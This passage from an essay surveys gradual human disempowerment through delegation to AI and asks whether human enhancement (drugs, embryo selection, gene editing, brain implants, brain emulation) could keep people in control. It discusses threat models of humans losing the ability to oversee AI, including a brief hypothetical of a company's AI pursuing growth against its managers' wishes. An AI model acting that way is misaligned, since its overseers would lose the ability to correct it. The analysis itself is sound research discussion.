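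*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how governments might lose the ability to reverse course. In this account, officials bypass human judgement because it is slow. People then get less practice at judging, which makes bypassing them look more reasonable. Experts leave, and eventually replacing them becomes too expensive. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These timescales come from the paper's assumptions, not from data about any government, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism doesn't require very advanced AI, because any skill can fade when people stop using it.

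### How much people have delegated so far

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". In their scenario, AI systems first write emails, then manage projects and later run whole supply chains. By then people may have lost the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

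Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting this process by measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and its role in law and policy. Official statistics don't record whether a person or a machine made a decision, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is indirect and patchy.

AI helped with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and AI can help with a task without making the decisions. However, in September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people gave Claude a complete task, with little further discussion, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use consisted of handing work over. But by November, people chatting with Claude were again working alongside it more often than handing work over. These figures cover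 one company's customers and give little information about how important the tasks were.

Software companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and people have struggled to review it fast enough. Governments have mostly been more cautious. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, hoping to reduce corruption. But the title was largely symbolic, because the decree made Rama responsible for the system.

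Worryingly, people may also fail to catch errors in what AI tells them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice was sound. The doctors were free to reject the advice, but they missed many of the errors.

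Skills may also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The clinics could respond by having doctors practise without AI.

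People are a long way from permanent disempowerment. They still have the authority to overrule machines in nearly all important decisions, but in some places they have lost some of their ability to judge when to do so.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and a largely passive public. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their freedom may organise, and governments may respond.

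Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. Countries also differ in their laws and traditions. The European Union, for instance, might cushion workers against job losses, while China's government could control the technology more tightly than America's does. A single, worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore only one of many possible futures.

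He thinks people may react strongly before very powerful AI arrives, simply because they expect it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" if it is large enough to redirect the technology. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming people.

But Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail, and that a defeated revolt might strengthen those in power for decades. The Luddites did not stop the mechanisation of textiles. Kulveit and colleagues also allow that some people may resist, but they expect them to lose out to competitors who don't, and they expect AI-equipped police to make protest harder.

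The disagreement is largely about timing. The screenwriters' strike worked because the studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for the writers. Workers whose employers no longer needed them would have no such leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while machines still do the work badly, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

### Whether owners, voters and leaders would keep their hold

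According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, people would keep their economic power even if they lost their wages, because they would still own the companies, land and machines, and AI systems could invest the profits for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition might push that pay down to the cost of running those systems, or governments could tax it. As long as people had most of the money, they would also decide which culture was worth producing.

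This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it is much less comforting for people who own little. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. If income came entirely from property, most of it would go to a small minority unless governments redistributed it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts this and describes extreme concentration of power as much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

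Owning property may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their rights. Someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on if they lose them, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage.

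Voters have a similar problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers the worry about political disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People would keep these legal rights, but using them may stop having much effect. In reply to the Alignment Forum post, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author mentioned that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Politicians could likewise go on signing laws that AI systems had written and few people understood.

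British kings, however, lost their power in open conflict, not through a long series of convenient decisions that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in another revolt. If AI systems never fight for power, the people at the top may be able to hold on to it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes this point about presidents and the heads of AI companies. There are only a few dozen of them, they have strong reasons to avoid their own downfall, and honest AI advisers could warn them of it.

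The post therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way that power could become concentrated or badly aligned AI could do more damage. It guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The defenders answer that an AI system can be aligned with an institution without being aligned with the people nominally in charge of it. For example, a company's AI might faithfully pursue the company's growth even when its managers would prefer to slow down. The managers could change its instructions, but they might not dare to if their rivals' systems were still pursuing growth.

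Good AI might make better decisions than people, so handing decisions over is not always a loss. Chin and colleagues discuss a possibility that the philosopher Adam Bales calls "disenfranchisement", in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Someone who mainly wants good outcomes may accept this if the systems are kind and competent, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves will not, even if life is comfortable.

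The critics' last argument is that gradual problems leave time for solutions. People could wait until they understood the problem better, then use advanced AI to help fix it. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post by one of the original authors, lists leaving the problem to future AI among the common ways people set the argument aside. Waiting is safe only if people notice the problem in time. Bargaining power can shrink while wages and GDP are still rising, and a government may listen to its voters for years after it has stopped needing them. If voters wait until it stops listening, it will have little reason to give them back their influence.

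## The transhumanist case for enhancing people to stay in control

People hand decisions to machines largely because machines decide faster or better. Many transhumanists want to enhance people so that human minds become more capable along with technology, and nobody has to give up decisions to keep up with it.

The best-known statement of transhumanist aims is *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998). Its 22 original authors included Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Max More. In 2009 the organisation Humanity+ adopted a version that looks forward to overcoming ageing and "cognitive shortcomings" but also warns that people could lose most or all of what they value, especially by misusing new technologies. It lists reducing existential risks and improving human foresight and wisdom among the urgent priorities, but does not explain how one would help the other.

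In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom proposed that transhumanism's core value was the opportunity to explore ways of living that present human bodies and brains rule out. This would require global security, technological progress and wide access to enhancement. He put security first because an existential catastrophe would permanently end this exploration.

Vinge was interested in intelligence amplification, which means making human minds more capable instead of building separate machine minds. He expected it to be the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. In 1993 he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated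 neural structures. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he was sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options.

Ray Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, expects people to merge with their machines. He predicts that in the 2030s people will begin using links between brains and computers to add a "nonbiological" part to their thinking, and that this part will do most of their thinking by the end of the decade. He doubts that unaided people could follow a superintelligence's decisions even if it explained them. He argues that if a program played the board game Go far better than any human, even the world's best player would not fully understand its explanations without a cybernetic enhancement.

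### How much control transhumanists want

Transhumanists agree that people should be free to enhance themselves, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should direct technology as a whole. *The Extropian Principles*, an early statement of More's philosophy, recommended "spontaneous order", meaning voluntary coordination with nobody in charge. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) argued that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy and society. He cared instead about each person's control over their own life and, like Popper, wanted people to reform institutions one at a time.

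More also wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which allows people to restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction and asks them to count the benefits people would lose. He thinks people learn by acting. He argues that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, the world would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

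More gives known threats precedence over hypothetical ones and accepts restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely. This is reasonable for many ordinary risks, but it fits existential risks badly because an existential catastrophe is always hypothetical beforehand. Under More's rule, a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere might have been too low to justify restrictions, despite the severity of the harm. He gives extra weight to irreversible harm but doesn't specify how much a small chance of extinction should count.

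People also disagree about how much foresight to demand because they have different things to lose. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, give the example of fossil fuels, where companies gain if work starts soon, but people whose water might be affected are better off waiting until the harms are clearer.

Max More worries that a global regulator could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone, and he prefers industry standards, published scorecards and pressure from investors. But Bostrom thinks that avoiding ruin may take much stronger global government. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More reports that many early transhumanists were broadly libertarian and that liberal democrats later became equally prominent. He thinks only the liberal democrats are likely to favour a world government. In one scenario, a machine superintelligence would control that government,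 which might keep people safe but would hardly leave them in control.

Vinge thought that if superhuman intelligence was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a country forbidding it only makes sure someone else gets it first. He hoped people could still influence the conditions in which superhuman intelligence began, although, as with an avalanche, they might not know which way to push.

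### The argument in steps

None of these texts contains the whole argument for staying in control through enhancement, but one can put it together from them:

1. People can control technology only if they understand it well enough to foresee its effects or correct them in time.
2. With their present minds, people's understanding is falling behind.
3. People can make human minds much more capable.
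4. Enhanced people would keep human values.
5. So people can keep technology under human control by enhancing themselves.

The second step is true of individuals, since each person understands a shrinking share of what humanity knows, but less obviously true of groups. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of specialists together build very safe ones. The third step depends on what enhancement methods can achieve, and how soon.

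Even if the first four steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because understanding is necessary for control but not sufficient. More intelligent leaders might have foreseen the nuclear arms race more clearly and still built the missiles. The argument must therefore also assume that enhanced people would be better at cooperating. They might be, if they were more patient or better at checking whether others were keeping their promises, but intelligence also helps people cheat. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that enhancement would improve people's chances of staying in control.

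### Whether smarter people would close the gap

Enhanced people would invent technology as well as control it. Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human minds were driving it, and this applies to enhanced humans as much as to machines.

As with AI, some delays would remain however clever people became, so enhancement could widen the gap between a technology's growth and people's ability to correct it. Suppose a technology's capability doubles every six months and a correction also takes six months, half of it spent waiting for elections and safety trials. If enhancement makes people twice as fast at everything except waiting, capability doubles every three months but a correction still takes 4.5 months. During each correction, capability grows by a factor of 2^(4.5/3), or about 2.8, instead of 2.

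Inventors also have to wait, for example for experiments to finish. If waiting takes up half their time as well, the doubling time falls only to 4.5 months, and capability again doubles during each correction. So whether enhancement helps depends partly on whether inventing or correcting involves more waiting.

Transhumanists can reply that greater intelligence would improve foresight more than it would speed up invention. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), that extra intelligence should help most where people can't rely on trial and error. This is plausible if people use their new abilities for foresight. However, a company has a reason to have its cleverest staff work on new products, and less reason to pay them to look for dangers that would mostly affect other people.

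### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala argues that many of the things people value survive only because of limits that technology will remove. He compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself. Spiegelman repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that had lost the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 genetic letters to 220.

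Nobody can yet merge their mind with someone else's, copy themselves or rewrite their own desires. Sotala thinks these limits confine everyone to a small range of possible minds. Once people can escape the limits, those who give up friendship, stories and jokes may outcompete those who don't, as in Bostrom's scenario of minds that do nothing but work. Bostrom proposed preventing this with a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, but Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

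The comparison has limits, because Spiegelman's dish rewarded only fast copying. Human societies also reward people for being trustworthy and good company, and governments can ban some changes to the mind. But people could also lose their values without any competition. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems a little less unappealing, so they make another adjustment, and then another. If each change preserves 99% of what they care about, they keep only about 37% after 100 changes (0.99^100), even though they chose every change.

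One reply is that people have good reason to protect their values. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it also made her cleverer. Enhanced people might be better at predicting how a change would affect their values, and they could make each change reversible and ask friends who hadn't changed to watch for problems. These precautions would work less well over very long lives. Vinge argued that a mind has to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it once was.

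Some transhumanists don't want to preserve every human value anyway. According to More, they don't think human nature has any claim on people's allegiance. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and had thought about it as clearly as possible. On this theory, enhanced people might discover values that present-day people already have but can't yet appreciate.

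This would explain why a change in what people want isn't always a loss. But it also makes the fourth step of the argument hard to test, because if people count every change as a discovery, nobody can show that an enhancement has corrupted someone.

### Who would get enhanced first

One of Vinge's early readers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the point seriously. He thought people had evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than an amplified human one. If he was right, enhancing people could be more dangerous than building machines, at least in this respect.

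Bostrom answered by making wide access a condition of the transhumanist project, and Kurzweil also wants to spread the powers of AI widely. New technologies often become cheap. Mobile phones were a luxury in the 1980s, but now most of the world's adults own one.

But a falling price doesn't let latecomers catch up if the technology keeps improving. If each enhancement takes ten years to reach everyone and a better version appears every two years, the first users stay five versions ahead of the last. If each version makes people 10% more capable, the first users are about 61% more capable than the last (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Their lead would stay the same size until the improvements ran out or governments paid to spread them faster.

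Wide access is dangerous too, because enhancing everyone would include enhancing the few people who want to cause mass destruction. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a similar point in 2008 and concluded that improving people's moral character was urgent. But moral enhancement would have to reach the people who least want it, which is hard to reconcile with the wide personal choice that Baily and colleagues favour. Transhumanists therefore have to weigh the risk of an elite taking control against the risk of giving everyone dangerous abilities.

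### What the human part would have left to decide

Kurzweil himself asks where human decision-making will be once people's thoughts depend largely on nonbiological systems. He expects the nonbiological part of their thinking to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same. If the two parts started out equal and the nonbiological part doubled every year, the biological part would make up less than 0.1% of the total after ten years.

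Something like this has already happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament for teams of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Sotala quotes Bostrom's scenario in which people hire outside programs to do their arithmetic, then put their thoughts into words, and finally make their personal decisions.

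Kurzweil argues that AI will in an important sense "be" us, because it grows out of an economy and civilisation that people have already built with machines. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, he adds that the nonbiological part will still belong to this civilisation because humans, or machines made by humans, will have created it. In the Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. By that definition, merging with machines is a very human thing to do.

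These answers explain where the machine part comes from but don't address the worry about what it does. Parents create their children and still can't control them for long. And if companies supply the machine part, a software update could change what a customer wants. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) criticises Kurzweil's latest book for neglecting ethical, social and existential dilemmas like these.

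A more useful answer comes from More, who explains that most transhumanists think a mind depends on how its parts work, not on what they are made of. If synthetic parts gradually replaced someone's neurons and did the same job, the same person might continue to exist. In that case, asking whether the biological part still decides would make no more sense than asking whether the left half of the brain does.

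However, Kurzweil wants the new parts to do far more than the old ones, so it is less clear that the result would be the same person. A practical test, following Chin and colleagues' definition of control, is whether people can still revise their goals. If someone switches off an implant for a week and still agrees with the choices they made while using it, they have some evidence that it serves them. They can't make this check if they can no longer think properly without the implant.

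### Fukuyama's rejection and Verdoux's pessimism

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is a bioconservative, someone who opposes using technology to alter human nature. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that equal rights rest on an essence that all humans share. He feared that equality would lose its basis if some people altered that essence. That would also undermine the case for enhancing people to stay in control, because enhancement would damage the political institutions through which they control technology.

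A transhumanist can reply that people already differ greatly in intelligence, and democracies still give each of them one vote. But equality might be harder to maintain if the differences became much larger.

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, objects that Fukuyama offers no practical way to control the dangers of other new technologies. That is a little unfair, since Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology. But a ban on enhancing people would not by itself stop anyone from making a deadly germ.

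Although Verdoux supports enhancement, he doubts that technology has brought progress. He cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen's evidence that people's health declined after they took up farming and, for most, did not clearly improve until the twentieth century. He also argues that many of technology's triumphs solved problems that earlier technology had created. By his count, humanity faced one or two kinds of existential risk before 1945, whereas Bostrom listed 23 in 2002. The higher count is weak evidence of greater danger, because it depends on how finely someone divides the risks.

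Verdoux accepts that developing enhancement technologies will make self-destruction more likely, but thinks the alternatives are worse. If governments banned a whole field such as genetic engineering, amateurs might continue the work in secret, with fewer precautions than professional laboratories take. A ban on altering humans would have the same problem and would leave other dangerous technologies in use. Going back to hunting and gathering would cause mass starvation, because the earth could not feed its present population that way. He therefore calls enhancement the "safest unsafe passage into the future". He adds that enhanced minds would be best able to understand and control the new dangers.

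This argument can succeed even if enhancement doesn't guarantee control, as long as enhancement is less dangerous than the alternatives. But it works by ruling out those alternatives, so it depends on having considered all the serious ones. Verdoux gives little attention to slowing selected technologies or developing defences first. He may also exaggerate how much people would do in secret. Bans on heritable editing did not stop He Jiankui, but the three known births are surely far fewer than there would have been if clinics everywhere had been free to offer it.

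Verdoux was a pen name of the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres (2009) called this endorsement of transhumanism tentative in *Rational Capitulationism*, and has since become one of the movement's best-known critics.

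## Whether human enhancement can keep pace

Enhancement can help people stay in control of technology only if it makes them noticeably more capable before they lose that control. Most available methods are weak, and most methods that might have large effects are decades away.

### Drugs and training

Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of "smart drugs" in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test scores by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these effects are equivalent to about 3 and 2 points, and they last only while the drug is active.

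The drugs may not improve judgement. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers a hard puzzle, choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. The volunteers worked longer and tried more combinations on the drugs, but chose their moves less well.

Education has a larger and more lasting effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Computer games that train working memory make people better at similar games but do little for their general reasoning.

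In forecasting tournaments run between 2011 and 2015, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a lesson of less than an hour on probability and common biases reduced people's forecast errors by 6–11%. This may be the most useful result for improving predictive capacity. The gain is modest, but governments could have it almost immediately.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one at a time. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain, compared with choosing at random, is about

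r × s × E(n)/√2

Here r is the correlation between the score and the trait, s is the trait's standard deviation, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings share much of their DNA, which makes the variance of their scores half that of unrelated people. If r is 0.3 and s is 15 IQ points, choosing the best of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 15 × 1.54/1.41, or about 5 points.

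More predictive scores help much more than extra embryos. Doubling r doubles the gain, but going from ten embryos to 1,000 only raises E(n) from 1.54 to 3.24.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 11.5 IQ points. This assumes that parents can select on all of the variation between siblings, a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which under the formula requires a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ.

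The scores geneticists actually had were far weaker. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the differences in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to simulate couples and their embryos. The best of ten embryos was about 3 points above average, and the best of five was about 2.5 points above.

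Scores have improved since then. In 2025 *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimated the gain from one start-up's IQ predictor at 6 to 9 points. In September 2026 another start-up, Nucleus Genomics, described a model that explained about 19% of cognitive differences within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company's figure of 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points, which is what the formula gives when r is 0.44.

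*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that common genetic variants could explain about a third of the differences in IQ scores, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 9 points. Better intelligence tests would raise that limit somewhat.

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences the score explains | Average gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 3 points |
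| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 7.2 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

These are all calculations, because no child chosen as an embryo for a high predicted IQ has yet grown up. Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, 310 IVF cycles with unusually good prospects produced 1,722 embryos, an average of about 5.6 per cycle. The chosen embryo may also never become a baby. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the results of screening embryos for disease, accounts for this and shows that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high.

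The loss can be large. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and tries them in order of score. Under Nucleus's model, the expected gain would be 5.4 points if the top embryo were certain to lead to a birth, but it is only about 3 points because the parents may have to move down the list.

Parents also cannot count on getting the average gain. In one example from Karavani and colleagues, the chosen child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of being below the population average. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a gain of 6 points and notes that one person's results typically differ by 8 points when they take a test twice, 30 days apart. This variation is a good reason for a couple not to expect much, but it matters less for a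 whole population, because errors in individual tests average out across thousands of children.

American professional bodies are sceptical. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM 2025) concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, even for diseases. In September 2026, an advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or withdraw some of its claims. Nucleus said it would appeal.

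If IQ follows a normal distribution, raising a group's average by 5 points nearly triples the share who score above 145, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. But only about one in 40 American babies is conceived through IVF, so if all of them gained 5 points, the number of American children scoring above 145 would rise by less than 5%.

Those children would also have to grow up. An embryo chosen now would be a baby in 2027, an adult in the mid-2040s and perhaps a fully trained scientist in the 2050s.

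### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Laboratory staff would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, and combine those into new embryos for the next round. Each round might take six months or less. At 7.2 points a round, five rounds would add 36 points in under three years.

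That figure is too optimistic, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The scores also become less reliable as embryos become less like the people whose DNA researchers used to build the scores. Inbreeding is also a problem, and dealing with it would require either using many donors or devoting some of the selection to removing harmful genes. Either way, the children would be less closely related to their parents than ordinary children are, which could put many parents off.

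The main technical obstacle is making working human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Scientists have done this in mice, and the pups were healthy. *Iterated embryo selection* reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected the first human birth from such cells in the 2030s. In the surveys it cites, only 13–28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was also unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

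If the forecasters are right about the 2030s, and scientists then need a few years to make repeated rounds safe, the first children could reach adulthood around 2060.

### Editing many genes at once

Selection is limited to variants the parents already carry, whereas editing could introduce any variant. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation through selection, which for IQ is 15 points. With a score as good as Nucleus's, the formula gives about 1,000 embryos, still far more than any couple can produce.

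Gene editing, unlike selection, requires knowing which variants cause a difference. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant that has no effect on intelligence can still predict it because it sits next to one that does. Editing the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Geneticists have found tens of thousands of variants associated with common traits and diseases but have identified very few of the causal ones with certainty.

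Editors would also have to make many changes safely in one embryo, because each variant has such a small effect. Common variants linked to height typically change it by about a millimetre, or 1.5% of a standard deviation. If the variants for intelligence have effects of that size, each changed copy would add about 0.22 IQ points, and a hundred changes would add about 22. If the editors had misidentified half the variants, the gain would be only about 11.

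Errors add up in the same way. If each edit had a 0.5% chance of causing serious damage somewhere in the genome, about 39% of embryos with a hundred edits would have at least one such error (1 − 0.995^100).

Even a perfect edit can do harm, because most variants affect several traits. For example, people without a working copy of CCR5, the gene He Jiankui tried to disable, are more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Visscher and colleagues warn that scientists would find it very hard to predict how a new combination of variants would affect an embryo's development.

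A paper on gene editing for common diseases estimates that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. A few edits might greatly reduce the risk of such diseases. In the paper's model, changing ten variants reduces the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%. No such short list of variants exists for intelligence. If the 30-year estimate also holds for intelligence, the first edited adults would appear around 2075.

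Researchers made progress in June 2026, but on much smaller changes. Conventional CRISPR editing cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can damage or destroy a whole chromosome. A team at Columbia University avoided this damage with base editing, which changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands (Moran, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). The researchers never intended to use the embryos for a pregnancy (Gefen, 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*).

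The law would also have to change. Besides the national bans on edited pregnancies, a clause that Congress first added to US spending law in 2015 stops the drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

Editing genes in the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 LessWrong post, proposed this. But doctors would need to deliver the editing molecules to billions of brain cells, and many of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect before birth or in childhood. Nobody knows how much the editing would raise an adult's intelligence.

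### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface records electrical activity in the brain and turns it into commands. Most people with an implanted interface are paralysed. One review counted 67 people who had received one in research studies up to the end of 2023. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had 21 trial participants by January 2026.

Engineers measure the speed of brain-computer interfaces in bits per second. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen conveys 10 bits, so someone who picks correctly once a second communicates at 10 bits per second. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor with his thoughts. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Implants that decode attempted speech have reached 62 words per minute, which is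 roughly 5 bits per second because English words are fairly predictable.

For paralysed people, these devices can be life-changing. For everyone else, the mouse is still slightly faster and requires no surgery.

Better electrodes may not raise these speeds much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They got similar figures for typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that a healthy person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, no faster than over a telephone.

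Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected that this leaves out a lot of what the brain does. A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it. An implant might be able to use some of that fast, unconscious activity, perhaps to control a robot's limbs. But deciding whether to approve a new technology is much more like the slow tasks that Zheng and Meister measured.

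More bandwidth would improve judgement only if communication were what limited it. A minister's decision to ban or permit a chemical can be communicated in a single bit, but working out which answer is right might take months of reading, experiments and argument. If an official spends 5% of the working day typing and clicking, an implant that made this instantaneous would save only that 5%. Faster input has similar limits, because people can already get far more text on a screen than they can absorb.

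An implant could help more if it improved thinking itself. The best evidence so far concerns memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place, using patterns recorded when each patient had remembered something. The patients' memory improved by about 35%. The study was small, and many of the patients already had impaired memories, so the result doesn't show that implants would help healthy people.

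A computer could also do some of the thinking and pass the answers to the brain, as Kurzweil imagines for the 2030s. Such an implant would be more convenient than asking an AI system a question and reading the answer, as people can already do, but it would not make it any easier to tell whether the answer was right.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy might run faster than the original, and people could make as many copies as they had computers to run. Emulation is therefore the one kind of enhancement that could, in principle, speed up as quickly as AI does.

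To scan a brain, researchers cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. AI then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Correcting the map took about 33 years of human labour. At that rate, a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would take 20 million years, so tracing one depends on AI making far fewer mistakes.

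A year later, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The sample contained about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections, and the images took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the sample, so scanning one in the same way would produce about two million petabytes.

A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to model the brain, because it shows which neurons connect but not everything about how they behave, how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with learning. In 1986, scientists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, and decades later they still couldn't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map.

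Work on flies has been more successful. Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the fly map the same simple rule for when to fire. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed, although separate software handled the details of its movements. This is impressive for such a crude model, but a copied person would need their memories, and nobody has shown that the model contains any of the original fly's memories.

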